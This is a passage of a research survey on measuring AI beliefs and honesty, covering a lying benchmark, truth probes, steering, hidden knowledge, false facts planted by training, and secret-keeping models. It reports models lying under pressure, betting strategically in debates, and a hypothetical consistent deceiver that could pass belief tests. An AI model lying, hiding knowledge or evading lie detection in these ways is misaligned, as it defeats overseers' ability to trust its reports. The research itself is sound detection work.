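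The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Each contains a claim, the correct answer, a neutral question about the claim and a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false. For example, the claim might concern the US poverty rate in 2020, and the prompt might request a press statement for someone who would prefer a different figure. The researchers ask the neutral question three times and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model identifies the position each response takes, and a program compares these positions.

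| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | True answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | above 5% | honest and accurate |
| above 5% | below 5% | above 5% | a lie, from an accurate belief |
| below 5% | below 5% | above 5% | honest but inaccurate |
| below 5% | above 5% | above 5% | a lie that happens to be true |

The bottom row distinguishes this benchmark from a test of accuracy. Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before, and none was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten well-known models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest.

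Several steps in the benchmark rest on assumptions. Ren and colleagues built the intent to deceive into the scenarios and didn't check for it in each response, so a model that took a prompt for a writing exercise would still count as lying. They tried to exclude obvious fiction, and models often admitted afterwards that they had lied, which supports the label. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) reports that in one of the six types of scenario, the prompt privately supplies the relevant facts, and Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes them instead of eliciting its belief.

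The definition also does not account for degrees of confidence. A model that is 55% sure of a figure and one that is 99% sure can give the same neutral answer five times, and both will count as liars if they contradict it. Calling the less confident model a liar seems harsher. Pressure might also change a weakly held belief, though Ren and colleagues removed prompts that offer new evidence to prevent this.

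The hardest question is why the neutral answer should count as the belief. It is a sensible measure for ordinary facts, because a model that says Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Smolin and Wilder's results support the method for strong models, whose plain answers predict their decisions well. But if the neutral answer defines the belief, a model that misleads people in every setting never counts as lying. The evaluation simulator, which tells its evaluators what they will conclude, would score perfectly as long as pressure in the prompt didn't change its answers.

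An audience can change a model's answer even when nobody asks it to say something false. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), debating models bet on their own victory and also wrote private reasoning. When the bets were public and the private reasoning contained a number, the bet and that number diverged in 20.4% of cases, the highest rate in any condition. Some models wrote that they were betting strategically. Researchers can compare the two numbers only because the models stated both in words, and the private number may not be the model's credence either.

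### Instructed choices and consistent pretence

In most of these experiments, the researchers give the model a decision to make and state the penalty for each mistake. This lets them calculate which choice a credence implies, but it also makes the task resemble an exam question in decision theory. Agents that run code or send emails usually have to work out for themselves which uncertainties matter. Sun and colleagues report that another 2026 study, by Yamin and colleagues, found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences when users specify different ones. A mismatch between what a model says and what it chooses may then reflect its preferences more than its beliefs.

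The range of cases is narrow too. Yamin's tasks are all medical, Smolin and Wilder's cover three domains, and nearly all the questions have two possible answers and call for one decision. Smolin and Wilder say that researchers still have to test whether inferred beliefs predict behaviour in other kinds of task. Good results on kidney disease and Werewolf make it plausible that they do for strong models, but a long project with many connected decisions gives a model more chances to act on one opinion and later on a different one.

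Testing a model on more kinds of task wouldn't expose consistent pretence. Suppose a model plays a doctor who greatly overestimates the risk of kidney disease in overweight patients. The network contains a better estimate, but the model bases every answer on what this doctor would think. Where the better estimate is 0.10, the model might state 0.60, recommend screening and accept bets at the doctor's odds. Its choices contain no information beyond the doctor's opinion, so it meets the sufficiency condition. They also shift steadily with that opinion, so it meets the monotonicity condition. Fitting Smolin and Wilder's equation would give a *z* of about 0.60 and predict the model's behaviour well.

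Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass their tests. A less careful one would fail if, for example, it stated 0.60 for a large group of patients but tended to spare the healthy ones an unpleasant procedure, because its choices would show that it could tell them apart. The tests can therefore detect pretence in a model's words that doesn't extend to its actions, which is probably the easier kind to produce by accident in training.

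## Experiments that read beliefs from a model's activations

If a model plays the pessimistic doctor in all its words and choices, its better estimate of each patient's risk may still be visible in its activations. Since 2022, researchers have used probes to look for such hidden estimates. Many hoped to build a lie detector that would compare what a model says with what its activations represent.

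### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each one through the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the activations at one layer and one token. They usually choose a token near the end, because a language model processes text from left to right and the activations at early tokens can't reflect later words.

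The record for each statement is a list of numbers *h*, often thousands of them. A linear probe turns the list into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The term *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* was 0. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a sum of 2.5 and a score of 0.92, while −0.5 and 1 would give a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a statement's score depends only on how far its activations lie along that direction.

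Researchers test the probe on statements left out of its training. They may report its accuracy, or the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. This chance, called the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. It depends only on how the probe ranks the statements, so the AUC can be high even if the probe scores every statement above 0.5.

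A high AUC shows that the activations carry information that correlates with truth in the test set, but not that the model uses this information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering, which means shifting the activations along the probe's direction.

A powerful probe might also compute the answer itself from activations that only record the question. Most researchers therefore use linear probes, and careful researchers compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

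### True statements and the word "not"

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained an early classifier of this kind, a small neural network with three hidden layers. Its inputs were activations from two models with about 7 billion parameters each. To check that it hadn't just learned facts about one subject, they trained it on five topics, such as animals and cities, and tested it on a sixth. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier in detail.

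Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b. It classified 69% to 97% of statements correctly, depending on the topic and layer. They then tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 38%, which is worse than guessing, since roughly half of the negated statements were true. A classifier unaffected by the word "not" would have classified only 18% of them correctly, so the word seems to have had little effect on this one.

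Adding training examples helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the original statements, including the ones whose negations they would test, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes correctly classified 53% to 60% of the negated scientific facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann concede that adding more negations would probably improve the probes, but they see a deeper problem in the labels. People can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and most of these are also commonly believed and easy to check online. A probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed would therefore do as well as one that detected truth, and might do better if some labels were wrong. The vault's human simulator had the same advantage when people made mistakes in its training data.

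Levinstein and Herrmann also deny that a probe's score is the model's credence, even when the score is accurate. Suppose a forecaster is paid for accurate predictions of share prices but has only an uncle's tips, which are always wrong. The forecaster does best by reversing them. The forecasts are then accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he thinks. To learn his opinion, one has to look at the shares he buys. Training likewise adjusts a probe to be accurate, regardless of how the model uses the same activations. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore require that the model use the state the probe reads, and they kept this requirement when they later proposed four conditions for belief-like states.

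### Looking for truth without labels

A lie detector would be most valuable on questions that people can't answer, but nobody has true-or-false labels for those. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed searching a model's activations for a feature with the logical structure of truth instead. If a statement is true, its negation is false, and they expected few other features of a network to follow this pattern.

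Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). Each version produces its own activations. From these, Burns and colleagues subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. The probe then gives each version a score, and training looks for weights that make this loss as small as possible on average:

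(*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))².

The first term, the squared difference, is a consistency term. It is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the other term, the square of the smaller score, penalizes uncertainty. It is zero only if the probe gives one of the answers a score of 0.

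| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Scores of 0.60 for a statement and 0.40 for its negation are consistent, but moving them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the probe's loss. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that training will therefore push the scores to these extremes however confident the model is. At best, the method could show which answer a model favours, but not whether its credence in that answer is 0.6 or 0.99.

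Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the same data. For the other five, the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, and an unsupervised probe of their activations was right 71.2% of the time. An ordinary probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Adjusting the threshold for a yes so that half of the answers were yes raised the models' own accuracy to 67.2%. This closed about half of the gap between the models' answers and the unsupervised probe without using activations.

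The best evidence for latent knowledge in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" came from a misleading prompt. The prompt began with several questions answered wrongly, which led the model UnifiedQA to give more wrong answers. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe reading its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the prompt, so the evidence comes mainly from one model, but it is what we would expect if a network could represent the right answer while writing a wrong one.

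### Features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logical structure doesn't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters. Let *g* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *g* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *g*. The loss is

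(*g* − (1 − (1 − *g*)))² + min(*g*, 1 − *g*)² = 0 + 0,

which no probe can improve on. They also proved a version for probes whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Choose any way of sorting the questions into yes and no. Wherever a given probe disagrees with it, replace both of the probe's scores *p* by 1 − *p*. Under a symmetrical form of the loss, the new probe does exactly as well as the old one, and it sorts the questions in the chosen way.

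The theorems don't establish which probe training will find. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, and truth might be the easiest feature to find in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews, where the probe was supposed to discover whether a review was positive. They randomly added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, and many probes separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly.

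In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of the review, which was again randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion. In another experiment, the prompts described only her general attitude, and almost half of the probes trained on the largest model learned to predict what she would say about companies. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. They expect later methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

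Levinstein and Herrmann's probes also did poorly on plain sentences and their negations. They achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.04 for sentences with it, so the probes had mostly learned to detect the negation, despite the step meant to hide it.

Further logical conditions wouldn't solve the problem, because the probability of "true and commonly believed" also adds up to 1 with that of its denial, as does the probability of "believed by most people". Coherence alone therefore can't identify a model's beliefs. But the network may still represent truth. In Burns's experiments, probes trained with labels did much better on the same activations.

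### One direction for truth or several

A probe trained on easy questions is useful for hard ones only if the model represents truth the same way in both. Some evidence suggests it does. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, credit Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark with showing in 2024 that a direction in the activations of several families of models separates true statements from false ones, and that this direction carries over between different kinds of fact.

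Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that probes trained to detect a model's errors transfer only between tasks that need similar skills. They take this as evidence against a universal truth feature. How well probes transfer also differs between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether an answer would be right and tested how well they transferred between three sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept about 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. For two other small models, they lost most of it.

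If a probe fails on a new topic, the model may have no opinion there, or it may record its opinion along a different direction. The failure alone doesn't show which. This is a problem when people want to use a probe on questions they can't answer themselves, because they can't check whether it works on the new topic.

### Steering a model along a probe's direction

Steering can show that a direction in a model's activations affects the output, but researchers still have to find out what the direction does. When a small model can't answer a factual question, it may refuse or invent something. Kazei found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B that separates the two. Steering along it made the model begin every reply with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third of the replies went on to refuse. Writing the same opening into the reply without steering produced refusals just as often.

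Steering the model the other way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers unchanged. The direction therefore seems to control how a reply begins and to have little to do with what the model knows. A researcher who knew only that a probe could predict refusals and that steering could cause them might have mistaken the direction for a representation of ignorance.

In other cases steering does nothing useful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied a small model that runs its layers four times for every token. A probe on the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its written reasoning predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities. Much of the probe's success could come from detecting how hard each question is, which would help predict wrong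 answers without assessing the model's reasoning. On a further set of questions, the token probabilities combined with a few simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because given two answers to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But another language model that read only the visible words did about as well. Every attempt to improve the probed model's answers by steering failed. Kirin therefore says the results don't show that the model itself uses what the probe detects.

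### Evidence that models know more than they say

Several research groups argue that a model's activations hold information missing from its answers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's activations often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, particularly for less common statistics. The linear model needed only a few dozen labelled examples. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before it answers.

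Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a precise form. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about obscure facts, such as who someone's spouse is or which company made a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. Then they scored every candidate in several ways and defined the model's knowledge, relative to a way of scoring, as

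*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer).

A model has hidden knowledge if some score based on its activations gives a higher *K* than every score based on its outputs. Gekhman and colleagues tried three output-based scores. Two used the probability of the answer's tokens, one with a correction for length and one without. The third was the probability of the token "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

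One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and one of the models, Gemma, gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Matching each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Token probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, asking the model about correctness did so in five, and a probe did so in all eight.

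Across all questions, *K* was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. To keep the probe from learning the facts itself, Gekhman and colleagues kept every person and thing in the test questions out of its training data.

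They call a *K* of 1 perfect knowledge, but it shows only that the answers are ranked perfectly. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080. If those scores were credences, the model would think each correct answer more likely wrong than right. When a person ranks the right answer first but doubts it, most people would call that a hunch rather than knowledge.

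### Beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes to predict hidden facts about a game from a model's activations just before it chose an action. They also asked the model for these facts directly. In one game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B, and the model has to work out how often the opponent plays each. In a form of poker, it has to estimate hidden cards, and in The Chameleon, it has to identify a player who doesn't know a secret word.

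The probes were more accurate than the model's own reports in four of five comparisons. To check that the probes weren't doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw information in the prompt. This predictor was nearly as accurate as the probe at predicting the opponent's habits, which takes little more than counting. It was near chance for quantities that take more calculation, so the network must have done some of that calculation.

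The information had only a limited effect on play. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different opinion of the opponent in the repeated game, the models' choices moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also calculated that a player who always chose the best action given the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, this player would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement.

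Part of that shortfall must have a cause other than a failure to use beliefs. In the sample game that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B earns more whatever the opponent does, so a player can choose it without any belief about the opponent. If payoffs are independent random numbers, about half of all such games have an action like this. The models fell short in nearly all games, so they must often have given some weight to the worse action even when the right choice didn't depend on the opponent. They were also biased towards certain action letters.

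Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded information an internal belief in the game-theoretic sense, and note that philosophers may mean something else by the word. Their two main results favour opposite answers to the philosophical question. A more accurate probe suggests that the network holds more information about its opponent, but the less this information affects the model's choices, the less it resembles a belief on any view that requires beliefs to guide action.

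### A model that always says yes

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, September 2026) traced where such information gets lost. The researchers gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters some premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes for all 1,200 conclusions, though only half were valid. The invalid ones differed from valid ones by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped nouns.

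Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on a model's activations to separate valid from invalid conclusions. It reached an AUC of 0.964 on arguments whose logical structures differed from those in its training data. The plausibility of the conclusions helped, since a similar probe still reached 0.817 without the premises, but it didn't explain the whole result. When the invalid conclusion was a grammatical sentence made by swapping roles, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

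Villuri and colleagues checked the model's output scores before concluding that it hid its verdict. At the last step, the network scores "yes" and "no", and the model answers "yes" whenever the margin, the "yes" score minus the "no" score, is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, so the model always answered "yes", but the margins were usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUC of 0.887. Most of the verdict had therefore reached the output scores, but it was lost from the answers because the threshold was badly placed.

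Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.93 and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% on arguments they hadn't used to choose the threshold. A margin of 2.93 corresponds to odds of about 19 to 1, so the corrected rule counts an answer as a yes only if "yes" has a probability of at least 0.95. In this model, a probability of 0.90 was therefore a sign that the conclusion was probably invalid, although anyone who took the token probability for the model's credence would have read it as strong confidence that the conclusion was valid.

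Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. They raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by lowering all the margins, and changed the ranking of the conclusions only slightly. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, it was right 90.2% of the time, about as often as the probe. An observer who tried several prompts could have found the verdict without reading the model's activations.

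The probe's advantage over the margin was smaller in larger models. With 8 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the margin. When the probe and the model still disagreed, either could be right. A model with 4 billion parameters got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and a probe judged 52 of those correctly. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must have been wrong about roughly 30 conclusions that the model had judged correctly. A lie detector that treated each disagreement as a lie would have wrongly labelled all of these correct answers as lies, and many of the other disagreements may have been simple mistakes by the model.

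Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but that conclusion is too strong for Gekhman's experiment. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their order, so a misplaced threshold can't explain why a probe ranks answers better than the outputs do. The tasks also differ. Villuri's models could check a short argument using only the prompt, while Gekhman's had to retrieve obscure facts from their weights. Still, the probe's advantage in Gekhman's experiment was only 12.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters. None of these studies probed a model with more than 70 billion parameters, partly because the companies with the strongest models don't let outsiders read their activations.

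### What activations add to everything else

The size of the probe's advantage depends heavily on which measure of the model's output researchers compare it with. In Gekhman's experiment, the gap for Llama was small only because asking the model whether an answer was correct worked well. The probe's lead over the probabilities of the answer's tokens was much larger. A study that compares activations only with token probabilities can therefore overstate how much information is missing from the output.

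In October 2026, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang) measured how much a model's activations improve predictions of its errors over a strong baseline. The baseline used the question, the answer, the token probabilities, the agreement between repeated answers and similar information. The two models tested had 7 and 8 billion parameters and answered questions about cybersecurity. Adding the activations raised the AUC by about 0.004 when the models had to recall a catalogue number and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

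The gain was smaller in the recall task because activations could add little to what the answers already showed. An error in that task was a catalogue number that didn't exist, and for one of the models, a classifier that saw only the numbers had an AUC of 0.983. Villuri and colleagues found a similar effect when models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, predicted errors better than a probe did, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments.

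Kazei compared predictions from a model's activations with predictions from features of the question alone. On a set of questions that Kazei wrote for the study, activations predicted Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers at most about 3 percentage points better than question features did. On two well-known sets of trivia, the advantage for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, 5.7 times Qwen's advantage on one set and 2.2 times on the other. Llama's developers trained their models to refuse questions that the models would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. Kazei mentions this as a difference from the other models, and it might explain why success is easier to predict from Llama's activations.

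These baselines suit an engineer who wants to catch errors, but they are less suitable for deciding whether a model expresses what it knows. Someone who has learned that a student always fails at long division can predict the student's mistakes from the exam questions, even if the student hasn't expressed any doubt. A small gain over such a baseline means that activations are of little practical use for catching errors there, but the network may still have computed things that the model's answers don't reveal. The margin is a better comparison for deciding whether the model expresses what it knows, because it is part of the model's own output.

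### Where the verdict is missing

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers don't indicate whether a statement is true.

| Situation | Ranking by output scores | Ranking by a probe | What would repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly set threshold | good | good | a new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the scores |
| Verdict computed but not passed to the output | near chance | good | a change inside the network |
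| No verdict | near chance | near chance | neither of these |

The model always said yes mostly because its threshold for saying yes was badly set. This counts against defining belief by answers to direct questions, since on that definition the model believed 600 conclusions that didn't follow. A definition that covers behaviour under many prompts is not affected, because the model's verdict showed in its answers when the prompt included worked examples.

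Output scores fall between behaviour and internals. The network computes them, and a user who sees only text can't read them, but they are also the probabilities with which the model would give each answer if the software sampled at temperature 1. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.97 for a valid conclusion and 0.90 for an invalid one. Software that always picks the more likely token will write "yes" both times. With sampling, about 3 answers in 100 would be "no" for the valid conclusion and 10 in 100 for the invalid one, so about a hundred samples of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. Someone who defines belief by dispositions to answer can therefore use output scores without giving up that definition.

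A second task came close to producing a case with no verdict. The model read a list of four to six moves that an ant made on a grid and had to say whether the ant ended up at a given position. It always said yes. The AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. Defining belief by direct answers again gives an absurd result, because the model would believe that the same ant was in two places. A broader behavioural definition avoids this result, because the model's answer doesn't depend on where the ant is and so gives no reason to attribute a belief about its position. A representationalist would probably agree, but would add that a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

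Only a verdict that the network computes but doesn't pass to the output could threaten the broader definition. Villuri and colleagues found faint signs of this. With two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. For the logical arguments, the difference shrank from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.008 in the largest.

Even a large difference wouldn't be enough to refute a behavioural definition. If the hidden verdict never affected the output under any prompt, a representationalist who requires beliefs to have a causal role wouldn't call it a belief. If it did affect the output under some prompts, a behavioural definition could include those prompts. The definition would be in doubt if the network used its verdict to work out each answer but the answers as a whole fitted some other belief better, as with the actor who plays a flat-earther and never drops the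 role. Nobody has found such a state in the ordinary models in these studies. Researchers could look for it more directly in models trained to misreport something, because they would know what the network was supposed to be hiding.

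## Experiments on models with beliefs planted in training

Researchers have no known answers against which to check a probe or a way of questioning a model, because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model believes. Since 2023, several groups have tried to create such answers by training a model to believe something, or to hide something it knows. They then test whether a method can detect the planted belief or the hidden knowledge.

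### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. The answers in the training examples were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice, but had a particular kind of mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so a model should call "23 + 14 = 47" false for Alice and true for Bob. Another task is to say whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not" or "never".

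Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They measured success by

share of the gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them. A stricter test used only Alice's easy questions for training and Bob's hard ones for testing, to represent a developer who can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. The probe's AUC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

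A network has to work out the true sum to answer like Bob in the addition task, but in the task with two sentences it could just look for "not". In the stricter test, the best type of probe recovered 86% of the gap for the sentences and 81% for addition. The networks apparently kept working out how the sentences were related even when Bob's answer didn't require it. A representationalist who thinks beliefs must help to produce behaviour could still count the internal state that represents this relation as a belief, because it helps to produce the answer when Alice asks.

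These models may not be misreporting anything. Several prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of a region. If Bob is always wrong in the same way, "yes" can be a correct report of his opinion. In that case, the experiment shows that a network can represent the truth alongside someone else's mistake.

### What a probe learns from honest answers

In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either one, as Mallen and colleagues noticed. On Bob's prompts, their probes mostly tracked the correct answer in the middle layers, but some tracked the model's output in later layers.

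Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely to every rival in the evaluation. A probe trained on the final layer with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true flag when the user was a rival. That looks as if the network had lost the truth or hidden it. But with rivals the expected answer is always the opposite of the truth, so

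AUC for the expected answer = 1 − AUC for the truth.

The same probe therefore predicted the answer the model was supposed to give with an AUC of 0.994. A second probe, trained on allies and rivals together, predicted the truth from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the wider range of cases may not explain the whole improvement.

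Checking a probe on more honest answers doesn't show whether it will track the truth when the model deceives. For one wording of the game, two probes of Llama 3.1 8B were both right in every case involving an ally, but on the same set of cases involving rivals, their AUCs for the truth were 0.080 and 0.986. The human simulator and the direct translator in the vault example also agreed on every training case. Jayabahu's remedy is to train the probe on labelled cases of deception, but developers don't have these if they haven't yet caught their model deceiving anyone.

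Jayabahu claims that a probe can decode the truth but makes no claim about belief. Since the prompt states the flag, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt. In another version, the models had to work out the flag by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes couldn't decode the truth from the first 16 layers but decoded it perfectly from later layers, so the network must have computed it. But none of the models deceived reliably in that version.

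Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the second probe's direction made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Even so, a model that picks the wrong one of two answers every time must somewhere use information about which one is right, though perhaps not through the direction this probe found.

### Training on documents that assert a false fact

The quirky models learned to give wrong answers while retaining the right ones internally. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to replace what a model takes to be true. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a detailed description of a world where it is true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the false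 facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F.

They compared this method with two others. One stated the fact in a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 they tried. The other, model editing, changed selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350 with 450.

If a model believes that cakes bake at 450 °F, it should use this temperature even when nobody has mentioned it. Slocum and colleagues asked models to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on the documents or given the prompt usually answered in line with the false fact, but edited models didn't do so reliably.

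The researchers then challenged the planted facts in three ways. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in a text that asserted the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some defended it with details from the invented world. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model mentioned that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F.

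The prompted models gave up the fact under pressure, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that they never really believed it. That doesn't follow, because a real belief can be easy to give up. A traveller who reads on a sign that a museum is open on Mondays may believe it until a guard says the sign is wrong, and the prompted models likewise had only one source. The pressure tests show how firmly a model holds a belief, which fits Slocum and colleagues' term "belief depth". Slocum and colleagues also discarded ambiguous answers, so their figures may make some models look more decided than they were.

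The third type of test used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. For most facts planted by prompts or documents, the probes classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. Ordinary models are right about most simple facts, so a probe that detects what is true will usually agree with one that detects what the model believes. On planted facts the two should disagree, and the probes usually matched what the model had learned. But they may have detected what is commonly accepted, because the documents describe a world in which bakers generally accept 450 °F.

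In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B by training it on documents, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They then repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe detect that it was false? |
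|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | never |
| Earlier event that could have happened | Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | for 2 of 5 facts |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | yes |
| Obvious falsehood | gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

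The facts that passed most easily were about events the model had no earlier information about. Planting such a fact is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning, which is a good reason to count the result as a belief. Obvious falsehoods did poorly in the other tests too. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but recognized it as an error when asked to criticize a text. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model partly fits the profile of someone who believes the law.

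Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can pick out a planted fact even when the model does not disbelieve it. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the strict probe partly detected how normal a text seemed. The probe also responded to features for hypothetical situations, which is closer to what one would expect if the model were only playing along.

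### Models that keep a secret

In another group of experiments, researchers train a model to use information while denying that it has it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. The third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

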